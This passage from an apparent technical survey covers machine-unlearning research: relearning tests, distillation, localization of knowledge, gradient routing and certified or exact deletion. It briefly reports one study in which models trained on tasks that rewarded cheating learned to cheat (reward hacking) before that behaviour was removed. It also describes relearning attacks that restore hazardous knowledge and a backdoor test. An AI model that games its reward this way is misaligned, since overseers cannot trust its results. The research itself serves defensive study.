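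The wording of the new data can matter as much as its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten text restored nearly all the missing information after about 24 steps. Text that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect. Training on "Ola Berg was born in Bergen" might therefore help restore Paulsen's birthplace, even though the sentence doesn't mention her.

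Results for unrelated data are mixed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) restored hazardous knowledge completely with a few relevant examples but failed with irrelevant ones. *BLUR* (2025) found that even loosely related, harmless text had some effect, and that text worked better the more it overlapped with the forgotten material. Kodama-style recovery from wholly unrelated data may be less common in language models than in tiny networks, where all the clauses share the same few neurons.

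A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version edited with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions. Some versions that regained little accuracy had already lost their general abilities.

### Copying only the outputs into a new network

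Distillation can produce a network without the hidden knowledge, because it trains the new network only to imitate the old one's outputs. In the proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the hidden features do not affect those outputs, so the new network cannot learn them.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this on language models with 100 million weights. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. A second model, trained only on English, served as the ideal result. They trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to match the English-only model's token probabilities in both languages until each nearly agreed with it.

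All three models then received up to 500 steps of Korean training. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the new network was about as slow as the model that had never trained on Korean. The same pattern appeared when multiplication and division were the abilities to be removed. The bilingual model's outputs had come about as close to the ideal as training could bring them, so its quick relearning is strong evidence that matching outputs does not remove an ability.

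In practice, nobody has an ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the resulting model into a new network. This made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as after retraining on filtered data. How well distillation works still depends on the model being copied. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems but only 62% on the wanted ones, and distilling that model worked less well than distilling one produced by a better unlearning method.

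Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the starting weights to

(1 − α) × (weights after unlearning) + αβ × (random noise)

UNDO shrinks a network's weights and adds noise, then trains the damaged network on the outputs of the undamaged one. A larger α shrinks the old weights more and replaces them with noise, while β controls the amount of noise. At α = 0, the weights don't change. Raising α made the network more resistant to relearning but required more training. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

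UNDO's advantage was smaller on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, equal to only 0.015% of its original training text.

No company would use this much computation to remove one person's birthplace. But developers often distill large models into smaller ones anyway, and handling a batch of unlearning requests before that step would add little computation.

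### When does resistance to retraining matter?

Some uses do not require unlearning to withstand further training. Paulsen's does not if people can reach the chatbot only by typing questions. Yong and colleagues accept much of this. They do not present their test as a requirement for every use, and they consider output scores useful when outsiders cannot see inside the model.

The most common relearning test, which trains the model on the forget set, is also a poor model of the threat to Edith Paulsen. Someone who trains the chatbot on the sentence "Edith Paulsen was born in Tromsø" already knows where she was born. *BLADE* (2026), for example, reports that its own method and a rival both performed worse after one pass over the forget set. However, that pass trains the model on the answers being tested. It is more worrying if the model recovers an answer after training on data that doesn't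 contain it, because an attacker can then learn something new.

Even without an attacker, a company that keeps training its chatbot might bring the birthplace back by accident, as *BLUR* warns. The company can deal with this with fairly little effort by repeating the forget-set questions after each update and removing the answer again if it returns. Those questions should include unusual inputs, since Hsu and colleagues recovered traces by using altered images, without any access to the weights.

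Ignoring relearning is harder to justify when the goal is to remove data, because any of the data's influence left in the hidden layers counts as a failure, even if no user ever extracts it.

That argument fails for dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights are public. An attacker may use a few relevant papers to recover much more of the knowledge. No method can stop a capable model from relearning a subject, so a realistic goal is to make relearning as slow as learning would be for a model that never knew the subject. The developer has to check relearning speed before release, because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded.

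## Models in which the location of the knowledge is known

If relearning is fast because the knowledge is still in the weights, the obvious remedy is to change the weights that store it. This is hard to test in an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which weights those are. Researchers first compared edits with the results of localization methods, and later trained models in which they had chosen where the knowledge would be stored.

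### Editing where tracing does not point

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, trying nine layers in all. If p is the probability of the false answer,

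rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

A score of 1 means the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 1. Facts that tracing placed strongly in layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to change there, though they should have been easier if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between the tracing result and the score was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

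ROME works so well that its scores varied little. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% may mostly reflect failures in that one layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

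The results suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute. If tracing places Edith Paulsen's birthplace in layers 16 to 20, an edit to layer 6 could still make the model answer "Bergen" without changing the weights in those layers. This is enough to correct an output, but the experiment measured only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the old fact was still recoverable.

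### Training the right weights and random ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They ranked the columns of each MLP layer's second matrix with three localization methods, then used NPO to train only the top 10% to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, and compared this with training a random 10%. Because forgetting and retention usually trade off, they measured both with extraction strength, plotted one against the other throughout training, and reported the area under the curve, where higher is better.

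| Columns trained | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Most active on the forget set | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random selection won on both models. This may be unfair to WAGLE and MemFlex, which normally score single weights and whole modules, and which Lee and colleagues had to adapt. The methods may also simply have picked the wrong columns. To rule that out, the team built models in which they knew the right ones:

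1. They trained a model on the retained authors only. This served as the retrained reference.
2. They picked a random 10% of the columns and trained only those on the forget set, so everything the model learned about the other authors had to go there.
3. They then unlearned those authors in two ways, by training the same columns or by training a different random 10%.

Training the right columns instead of random ones made no detectable difference with any of four losses on either model. With NPO on Llama, for instance, the right columns scored 0.619 and the random ones 0.625. The random columns could even be trained to make each MLP layer's output resemble the reference model's about as closely as the right columns could.

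Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of weights, which is convincing for outputs. But when they trained the random columns, the columns that had learned about the forgotten authors stayed unchanged, so the new changes must have been counteracting them. Further training might disrupt this effect and bring the answers back. The experiment didn't test relearning, where one would expect the choice of columns to matter.

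### Why localization methods cannot check each other

Suppose someone invents a method for finding the weights that store "Tromsø" and checks its results against causal tracing. If the two agree, both may be right, or both may have picked out the attention heads that only copy the city to the end of the sentence. *LACUNA* (July 2026) calls this kind of check circular because it measures only whether two methods agree, and neither has been confirmed.

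The problem affects some tests designed to look beyond outputs. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, rightly argue for examining a model's weights as well as its behavior, but their benchmark gets its target locations from an attribution method. *LACUNA* also cites evidence that such methods often select the same neurons for different memorized texts, which would make them unreliable as ground truth. Fixing the location before the model is trained on the data avoids this problem.

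### How LACUNA places the data

The researchers started with two existing models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, and taught them the personal details of invented people:

1. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. They left out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers.
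2. They continued training each model on a mixture of personal data and general text. For a text about someone in group 2, they computed the gradient for every weight, then set it to zero outside group 2's 5%. General text could change any weight.
3. They trained the last two layers briefly so that the model would answer questions about people.
4. They kept only people whose details the model could recite. For each kind of detail, 100 people from three groups formed the forget set and 100 from the other three formed the retain set.

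The weights to edit are therefore those assigned to the three forget groups, 15% of the eligible total. The researchers could then measure *localization precision*, which is how well an unlearning method's changes single out these weights. They give every weight a score, such as the size of its change, and calculate the ROC AUC, the probability that a random weight assigned to the forget groups scores higher than a random weight that isn't.

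Suppose unlearning changes two of the right weights by 0.4 and 0.1, and two other weights by 0.2 and 0. Pairing each right weight with each of the others gives four pairs. The right weight changed more in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that changes weights without regard to where the data are has an AUC of 0.5. The researchers tried several scores, including one that checks whether a change reversed what the weight had learned, and reported whichever gave each method the highest AUC.

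### What the existing methods changed

The table shows the results for email addresses on the smaller model. The middle columns give the share of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly. OracleGrad applies gradient difference only to the forget groups' weights, which was possible because the researchers knew where the knowledge was stored.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Localization precision |
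|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the answers, but it changed the weights that held them only slightly more than other weights. OracleGrad could change only the weights that held the answers, so its precision is high by design. Its forgetting and retention scores are more informative, because the simple loss it uses often does serious damage when it can change the whole model.

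The two methods' side effects differed more in the larger model. SimNPO lowered the general-knowledge score by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of detail removed, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Some of this gap may come from the learning rate, which was twice as high for SimNPO.

The test was also easier than Paulsen's request in one respect. Paulsen wants a model to forget her birthplace and keep everyone else's, which are the same kind of detail. The test's forget and retain sets always covered different kinds of details, because some methods had forgotten poorly when both sets covered the same kind.

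For the relearning test, the researchers trained each edited model on details it had memorized about people in neither set. They prompted it 200 times about each person in the forget set and counted a leak if the right detail appeared at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

Phone numbers and driver's licenses were an exception, as SimNPO resisted relearning of them as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model, although its precision there was 0.500, so an imprecise edit can sometimes withstand relearning. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, so some details may be hard to remove with any method.

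OracleGrad differs from the methods it is compared with in both its loss and the weights it trains. To isolate the effect of location, *LACUNA* would also have needed to test gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size. Lee and colleagues included that control but did not test relearning, as *LACUNA* did. Together, the two studies make it plausible that finding the right location matters more for lasting removal than for changing outputs, but neither proves it.

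Knowledge placed this way may also differ from knowledge in an ordinary model. The researchers scattered each group's details over random individual weights, and the models did not reliably memorize those details when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Even with 5%, they memorized less than a model trained without restrictions. Ordinary training might spread Paulsen's birthplace so widely that no small set of weights holds it. *LACUNA* acknowledges this possibility and suggests that developers training on sensitive data might do better to confine that knowledge to chosen weights from the start.

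### Reserving a place for knowledge to be deleted

The masks in *LACUNA* come from a technique called *gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed to make knowledge removable. Training normally passes gradients backward through the network, from the loss to the earliest layers. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient on each connection by a number α that depends on the training example x:

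gradient at v = sum over each u that uses v's output of α(x) · (gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

When α is 1 on every connection, this is ordinary training. Setting α to 0 on a connection stops the network from learning from the example through that connection, but does not change the network's output on that example.

Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to a network, route the unwanted material to those neurons during training and delete them afterward. They tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, deleting the extra neurons left less knowledge of forests than training a new model without the labeled stories did. They attribute this to *absorption*. Once the extra neurons can predict words about forests, they also reduce the error on unlabeled forest stories, which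 leaves the other neurons less to learn from those stories.

Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as more material was routed. When every forest story was labeled, leaving those stories out of training made the model most resistant to relearning them. Gradient routing was then only about as resistant as RMU, after correcting for the general damage it caused.

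In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, the team routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was not selective at first. The team then repaired the model with a little web text and retrained it on two biology texts. The loss remained 0.182 above its original level on biology and 0.032 above it on web text, a real but modest difference.

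Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the side effects with *selective gradient masking*. They mask the gradients of the weights themselves, so the masking doesn't disturb the gradients that other weights receive. They also train the network to manage without its reserved weights. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they treated three kinds of text differently:

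| Text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Set to zero | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining articles | On | All |

The model had 254 million weights. The reserved weights were those of 1 in 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. After training, the team set them to zero. The loss of general ability was equivalent to training with about 5% less computation.

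The relearning test measured how many training steps the model needed to get back to an unfiltered model's performance on biology.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The masked model relearned about as slowly as models that had never trained on the biology articles. It relearned slightly more slowly than the model trained with the weaker filter, but part of that difference probably comes from its lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training was stopped early to match its general ability, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages.

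They also measured how much unlabeled material leaks into the rest of the network. They trained small models on English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the final model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. The share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but all of these models are tiny by current standards.

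### Larger models and several removable subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each sensitive subject, so a company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. They measure a model's knowledge of a subject by *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on the subject only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Even complete removal wouldn't bring the ratio to zero, because general text also helps a model predict specialized text.

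GRAM closely matched models trained without the unwanted subjects, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. It covered five combinations of subjects with one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. It also resisted relearning much better than an unlearning method applied after training.

When all the data had labels, however, a simpler approach did almost as well as GRAM: Roland and colleagues trained a model without the sensitive subjects, then taught each subject to a small removable add-on. GRAM's advantage was clearest when only half the data had labels. Its compute ratio on the subjects to be removed was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and for the add-ons. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

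The same technique can confine a behavior to one part of a model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to train models on tasks that rewarded cheating, then removed most or all of the cheating by deleting the part that had learned it.

### A removable place for every document

These methods require someone to decide before training what knowledge might need to be removed. A company can do that for virology, but it can't predict that Paulsen will object to a sentence about her birthplace. Giving every possible request its own module would also take far too many weights.

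Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, avoid both problems by letting documents share neurons. In each MLP layer of a model with 1 billion weights, 500 neurons are active for every text. Each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles also gets a random 100 neurons from a pool of another 8,000. Two articles share on average only 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 of these pool neurons per layer.

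Nobody has to label which facts belong to which article. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, and these updates interfere with one another. An article's own 100 neurons receive far less interference, so they learn the facts specific to that article first, which leaves little training signal for the shared neurons to learn them. Facts that appear in many articles still accumulate in the shared neurons.

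To make the model forget an article, the researchers replace the article's combination of neurons with that of the most similar article. Facts found only in the forgotten article mostly disappeared, while facts that also appeared elsewhere remained, much as in a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the method also withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

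This works well as data removal, but as with retraining, forgetting one page wouldn't help Paulsen if other pages also give her birthplace. The company would have to find all those pages or treat them as a single source from the start. It would also need a way to choose which document's neurons to use for each question, whereas the main experiments supplied the correct article.

### Separation without deletion

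Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, also used gradient masking to test the idea behind CLUE's conflict components, that unlearning does more harm when wanted and unwanted knowledge share parts of the network. They trained six models on Wikipedia, applying selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. More masking made the models' activations for biology more distinct from those for other subjects. They then left the reserved weights in place and applied ordinary unlearning methods that did not use the location of those weights.

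With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. Separation helped much less with a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, and that benefit was within the margin of error. Masking may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, so this comparison is stronger evidence than earlier ones that changed one or the other.

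Most models in use today were not prepared this way. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to add the separation afterward in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. Hazardous text trains only a few designated experts, and general text trains the others with the designated ones switched off. This is meant to make the old copy of the hazardous knowledge fade from the ordinary experts before the developer deletes the designated ones. Attention and the experts that process every token stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain after the deletion.

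## Deletions and repairs that come with a proof

A model with a removable place for each subject still needs testing, because nothing proves that the deleted weights held all of the knowledge. A few methods do come with a proof, but they prove different things. For Edith Paulsen's request, the guarantees would be:

- *Exact deletion* produces the same model as retraining without the pages she lists.
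- *Certified deletion* produces a model statistically close to one that never saw those pages.
- *Provable repair* makes the model give an acceptable answer to each question she lists.

Only a repair guarantees anything about the model's output, and it may leave the influence of the pages in the weights.

### Retraining only a part

SISA, a method from 2021, prepares for exact deletion during training. A company using it divides its data into shards and trains a separate model on each (Li, Wang and colleagues, *PRUNE*, 2025). The models then vote on every answer. The company trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint after each slice. To delete a page from the fourth of five slices, it reloads the checkpoint from the third and repeats the rest of that shard's training without the page. The other models were not trained on the page, so they can stay the same.

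Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which can lower accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, before any deletion, SISA scored 90.3% on shopping records and an ordinary model scored 95.1%. The gap was one point on CIFAR-10. SISA also saves little when many requests arrive together, because 100 randomly placed deletions would usually affect every one of 20 shards. For a chatbot, the company would have to train 20 language models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them.

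### Deleting by subtraction

Cao and Yang's method of subtracting a record from stored sums is also exact, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend it to a longer process for building an image classifier. They call their models "written" because no weight comes from gradient descent. The first part is a fixed set of edge and color filters, which they designed without looking at any data, and ridge regression computes the remaining weights.

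*Ridge regression* minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the squared weights. With a single weight w, the answer depends on only two sums:

w = (sum of x·y) / (sum of x² + λ)

For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), with λ = 1, the sums are Σxy = 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 and Σx² = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so w = 8/(6 + 1) = 8/7. Deleting (1, 3) subtracts 3 from the first sum and 1 from the second. The new weight is 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6, the same as ridge regression gives for the other two points.

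The full process picks λ from a list by testing each value on validation images. It then labels a pool of 44,000 unlabeled images with its own predictions, adds them to the sums and fits the weights again, three times in all. Deleting one image could change the best λ or some of the predicted labels, and the next fit would then use different labels.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows how to find these changes without rechecking every image. If a deletion changes the weights by Δ, the gap between two classes' scores for an image changes by at most √2·‖Δ‖ times the length of the image's feature vector. With ‖Δ‖ = 0.1 and a feature vector of length 10, a class that leads by more than 1.41 stays ahead. In each round, the method rechecks only the images with smaller leads, and the theorem guarantees that the result is the same model that retraining would produce.

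Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 2,400 deletion requests on such models across three datasets. Every result matched a complete rerun, up to rounding error. The rechecks were necessary because, with hand-written features, a single deletion changed several hundred guessed labels per round on average.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. With hand-written features, the model scored only 49% on CIFAR-10, and letting it learn from its own guesses lowered this to 45.5%. Replacing those features with ones from DINOv2, a public image network trained on other data, raised accuracy to 98%. However, the guarantee then covers only the data added afterward, so people whose photographs helped train DINOv2 cannot have them removed this way.

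With a single ridge fit on DINOv2's features, deletion by subtraction was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining, while SISA was 4 to 14 times faster. For the complete process, the speedup fell to about threefold for deleting a labeled image from a dataset with 100 or 200 classes.

### What exact deletion does not hide

Someone who sees only the new model learns no more about the deleted records than a retrained model would reveal. But an attacker may also have kept the old model. In the ridge example, the weight changed by 5/6 − 8/7 = −13/42, which is the deleted point's error under the old weight, 8/7 − 3, divided by the new denominator, 6. Anyone who has both weights and suspects that (1, 3) was deleted can use this calculation to test that suspicion.

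Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on small models deliberately allowed to overfit. After a batch of 250 deletions, the attack ranked a random deleted record above a random other one 89% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and features. For single deletions the figure exceeded 99%, while an attack on the new model alone did no better than chance. When the company showed users only the predicted labels, the attack comparing the old and new models also performed close to chance on CIFAR-10. They tested no defense for models that also reveal their scores, but say that hiding a deletion would require adding noise.

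Exactness can also fail when people choose their requests after looking at the model. Suppose a model's features are built from 6 examples chosen at random out of 60, and a requester can see which ones. If the requester deletes 6 of the other examples, those features are certain to stay in place. Retraining would instead draw 6 examples at random from the remaining 54, and on average only 0.67 of them would match the original 6. Written models avoid this problem because they involve no random choices.

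Exact deletion, like retraining, removes the influence of only the examples named in the request. In a backdoor test on handwritten digits, deleting all the doctored images from a written model cut the attack's success rate to 0.4%, but deleting a tenth of them left it at 95%.

### Certified deletion by adding noise

For an ordinary network, no short list of sums determines the weights. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, settle for a model that is hard to distinguish from one that never used the forget data. For every set S of possible models, they require

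Pr[edited model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model is in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. They use ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If the reference procedure produced a model that outputs "Tromsø" in 1% of runs, the edited one could do so in at most about 2.7%.

The reference is not an ordinary retrained model. It is a model trained without the forget set that then goes through the same noisy procedure:

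1. Shrink the whole weight vector, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on retained data and shrink it to a maximum length C₁.
3. Take a training step with learning rate γ, then add random noise with variance σ² to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run T times, then fine-tune on retained data without noise.

The final fine-tuning cannot weaken the guarantee, since it never uses the forget data.

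For the basic version, the variance that suffices is

σ² = [9·log(1/δ) / (ε²T)] · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

After the first step, the edited and reference models can be at most 2C₀ apart. Each training step can then add at most 2C₁γ to that distance. The noise has to cover the total distance, but it can be spread over T steps. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, the part of the formula that depends on T is about 404 for one step, 8 for 200 steps and 12.5 for 800. The noise per step is therefore lowest at T = C₀/(C₁γ), which is 200 here. Unlike earlier certified methods, this one needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss.

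Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a network with about 20,000 weights. The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy. "All noise at once" adds the noise in a single step before fine-tuning.

| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

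Noisy fine-tuning saved a third of the passes that retraining needed to reach 30% accuracy, 44% of those needed for 40%, and less than a quarter of those needed for 50%. Even 50% is a low score for this dataset. In one plotted run, the noisy steps first reduced accuracy to almost zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining after about one pass. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network had kept useful information from its original training.

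Their settings make this doubtful. The run used a variant that also shrinks the weights, and by its formula each step halves them. After 30 steps, the original weights' direct contribution has fallen by a factor of about a billion. The noise vector added at each step has a length of about 35, while the clipped weight vector has a length of at most 20. The lead over retraining may come mostly from a better starting point for fine-tuning.

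The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so at the same noise per weight, a model with 7 billion weights would receive noise nearly 600 times as long. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method difficult to use on large models. For a harder test, they kept a public image network, ResNet-18, fixed and trained only three new layers on top. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, their method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining needed 34.

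Noise is unnecessary where an exact formula exists. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests on the same fixed features, exact deletion scored 96.2% and an older certified method for linear classifiers scored 94.8%.

### When many models fit the retained data

Older certified methods for simple models usually aimed for the weights with the lowest loss on the retained data. This works if only one set of weights does. An *overparameterized* model has enough weights to fit all its training data perfectly in many ways. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that the original model then already has the lowest loss on the retained data, so it meets the target without forgetting anything.

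Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The retained example has input (1, 0) and output 1, and the example to forget has input (0, 1) and output 5. The original weights, (1, 5), fit both. They also have the lowest possible loss on the retained example, even though the second weight comes entirely from the example to forget.

The loss on both examples is at its minimum here, so both gradients are zero and give gradient methods no direction for an update. Block and colleagues prove that, for any model that fits its data perfectly, a single update along such gradients can change the model only by adding noise. Language models don't fit their training text perfectly, but the gradient on an answer they have memorized well is also close to zero at first.

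Block and colleagues instead define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data:

minimize R(θ) among all weights θ that minimize the loss on the retain set

Here R measures complexity, for example by the length of the weight vector. In the example, this gives (1, 0), which contains no trace of the 5. To find such a model without retraining, the method uses only weight changes at right angles to the gradients of the retained outputs, which leave those outputs the same to a first approximation.

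They prove that this reaches the target exactly for linear models and, with a suitable extra penalty, for networks made only of linear layers. For a two-layer network with nonlinear neurons, they prove only that the result fits the retained data and has no more active neurons than there are retained examples. Their claim that such a network shows no trace of the larger dataset goes further than the proof, because the remaining neurons keep first-layer weights learned from all the data.

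The definition also depends on the choice of R, and ordinary retraining may not find the simplest model. Koloskova and colleagues' definition compares two procedures instead of two losses, so a procedure that returned the original model unchanged would not satisfy it.

### Turning required outputs into constraints

Provable repair starts by specifying the answers the model should give. Suppose we change only the final matrix's row for "Tromsø", by adding a vector d. If h is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, the score for "Tromsø" changes by d·h. Requiring that score to end at least 1 below the score for "Bergen" therefore gives a linear inequality in d. A *linear program* finds the smallest d that satisfies a list of such inequalities, or shows that none exists. CLUE's SAT formula, by contrast, doesn't guarantee anything about the model after training.

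The next table gives an invented example with two-number vectors. The gap is the score for "Tromsø" minus the score for "Bergen", and the size of a change is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Repair A requires only a gap of −1 or less for Paulsen and gives d = (−2.5, 0). Repair B also requires a gap of at least 1 for the Arctic Cathedral, which is in Tromsø, and gives d = (−1.33, −2.33).

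| Question about the location of | h | Original gap | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulsen's birthplace | (2, 1) | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Arctic Cathedral | (3, 0) | 5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Polar Museum | (1, 3) | 3 | 0.5 | −5.33 |

Repair A moves the cathedral to Bergen, while Repair B keeps it in Tromsø but moves the museum, which was not on any list. Each repair is provably the smallest for its list.

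Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing a weight can switch later neurons on or off, so the output no longer changes in proportion to the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, solve this by running two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are on, while the other computes the output and is the only one repaired. The output is then a linear function of the weights in any single layer of the second copy, and a linear program can find the smallest repair to that layer.

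In their example, a small network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. They require an output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If a, b and c are the changes to the relevant weights, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The smallest solution is a = 0.6, b = 1.13 and c = 0, which gives −0.8 and −0.2.

The same method can cover infinitely many inputs if the network is *piecewise linear*, meaning that it is linear within each region of inputs where the same neurons are on. To constrain the output along a line of inputs, we only need to constrain it at the ends of the line and at the points where the line crosses between regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur use this on images of handwritten digits, where one repair can cover every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one.

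### Patches for chosen training examples

Li and colleagues apply repair to unlearning. PRUNE leaves the original network as it is and adds a small patch that makes it misclassify a chosen training example x. Let m be a linear function that would change the label, and let n be a switch that equals 1 in the region around x where the same neurons are on and falls to 0 just outside it. The patch is

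ReLU(m + H·n − H) − ReLU(−m + H·n − H)

Inside the region, n = 1 and the formula reduces to m. Outside it, n = 0 and both terms are zero if m is between −H and H. A linear program finds the smallest m that gives a randomly selected wrong label the highest score throughout the region.

Theorem 1 of *PRUNE* states that the patch changes the label of x and of no other training example. This claim requires two conditions that the theorem omits. First, no other training example can lie in the same region as x, because the patch would change its label too. Second, H must be large enough everywhere, but the paper sets it from the values of m inside the region. If H = 5 and m reaches 7 somewhere outside the region, the patch adds 2 there.

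To remove many examples, PRUNE sorts them into clusters, computes one m for each cluster and repeats until a chosen share of the labels have changed. The theorem for this version guarantees that share but does not cover the retained data. On CIFAR-10, deleting 100 images lowered accuracy on the retained images by 1.5 points, and deleting 500 lowered it by 5.6. The 5.6-point drop means that the network newly misclassified at least five retained images for every image deleted.

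Li and colleagues regard the wrong labels as an advantage because an outside auditor can check them. Retraining without 100 CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy on those images by only 10 points, so an auditor could hardly tell from the retrained network's outputs that the company had deleted anything. But errors on exactly the deleted images also reveal which images someone asked to remove. PRUNE guarantees that the outputs change, but it leaves the original network intact, so the data still influences that network and anyone with the weights can detach the patch.

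### Outside the listed inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur's guarantee covers only the listed points or regions. Keeping the weight change small makes damage elsewhere less likely, but a small change can still alter the answer for an unlisted input, as the museum example shows. Their method minimizes the change within one chosen layer, so a smaller repair may exist in another layer.

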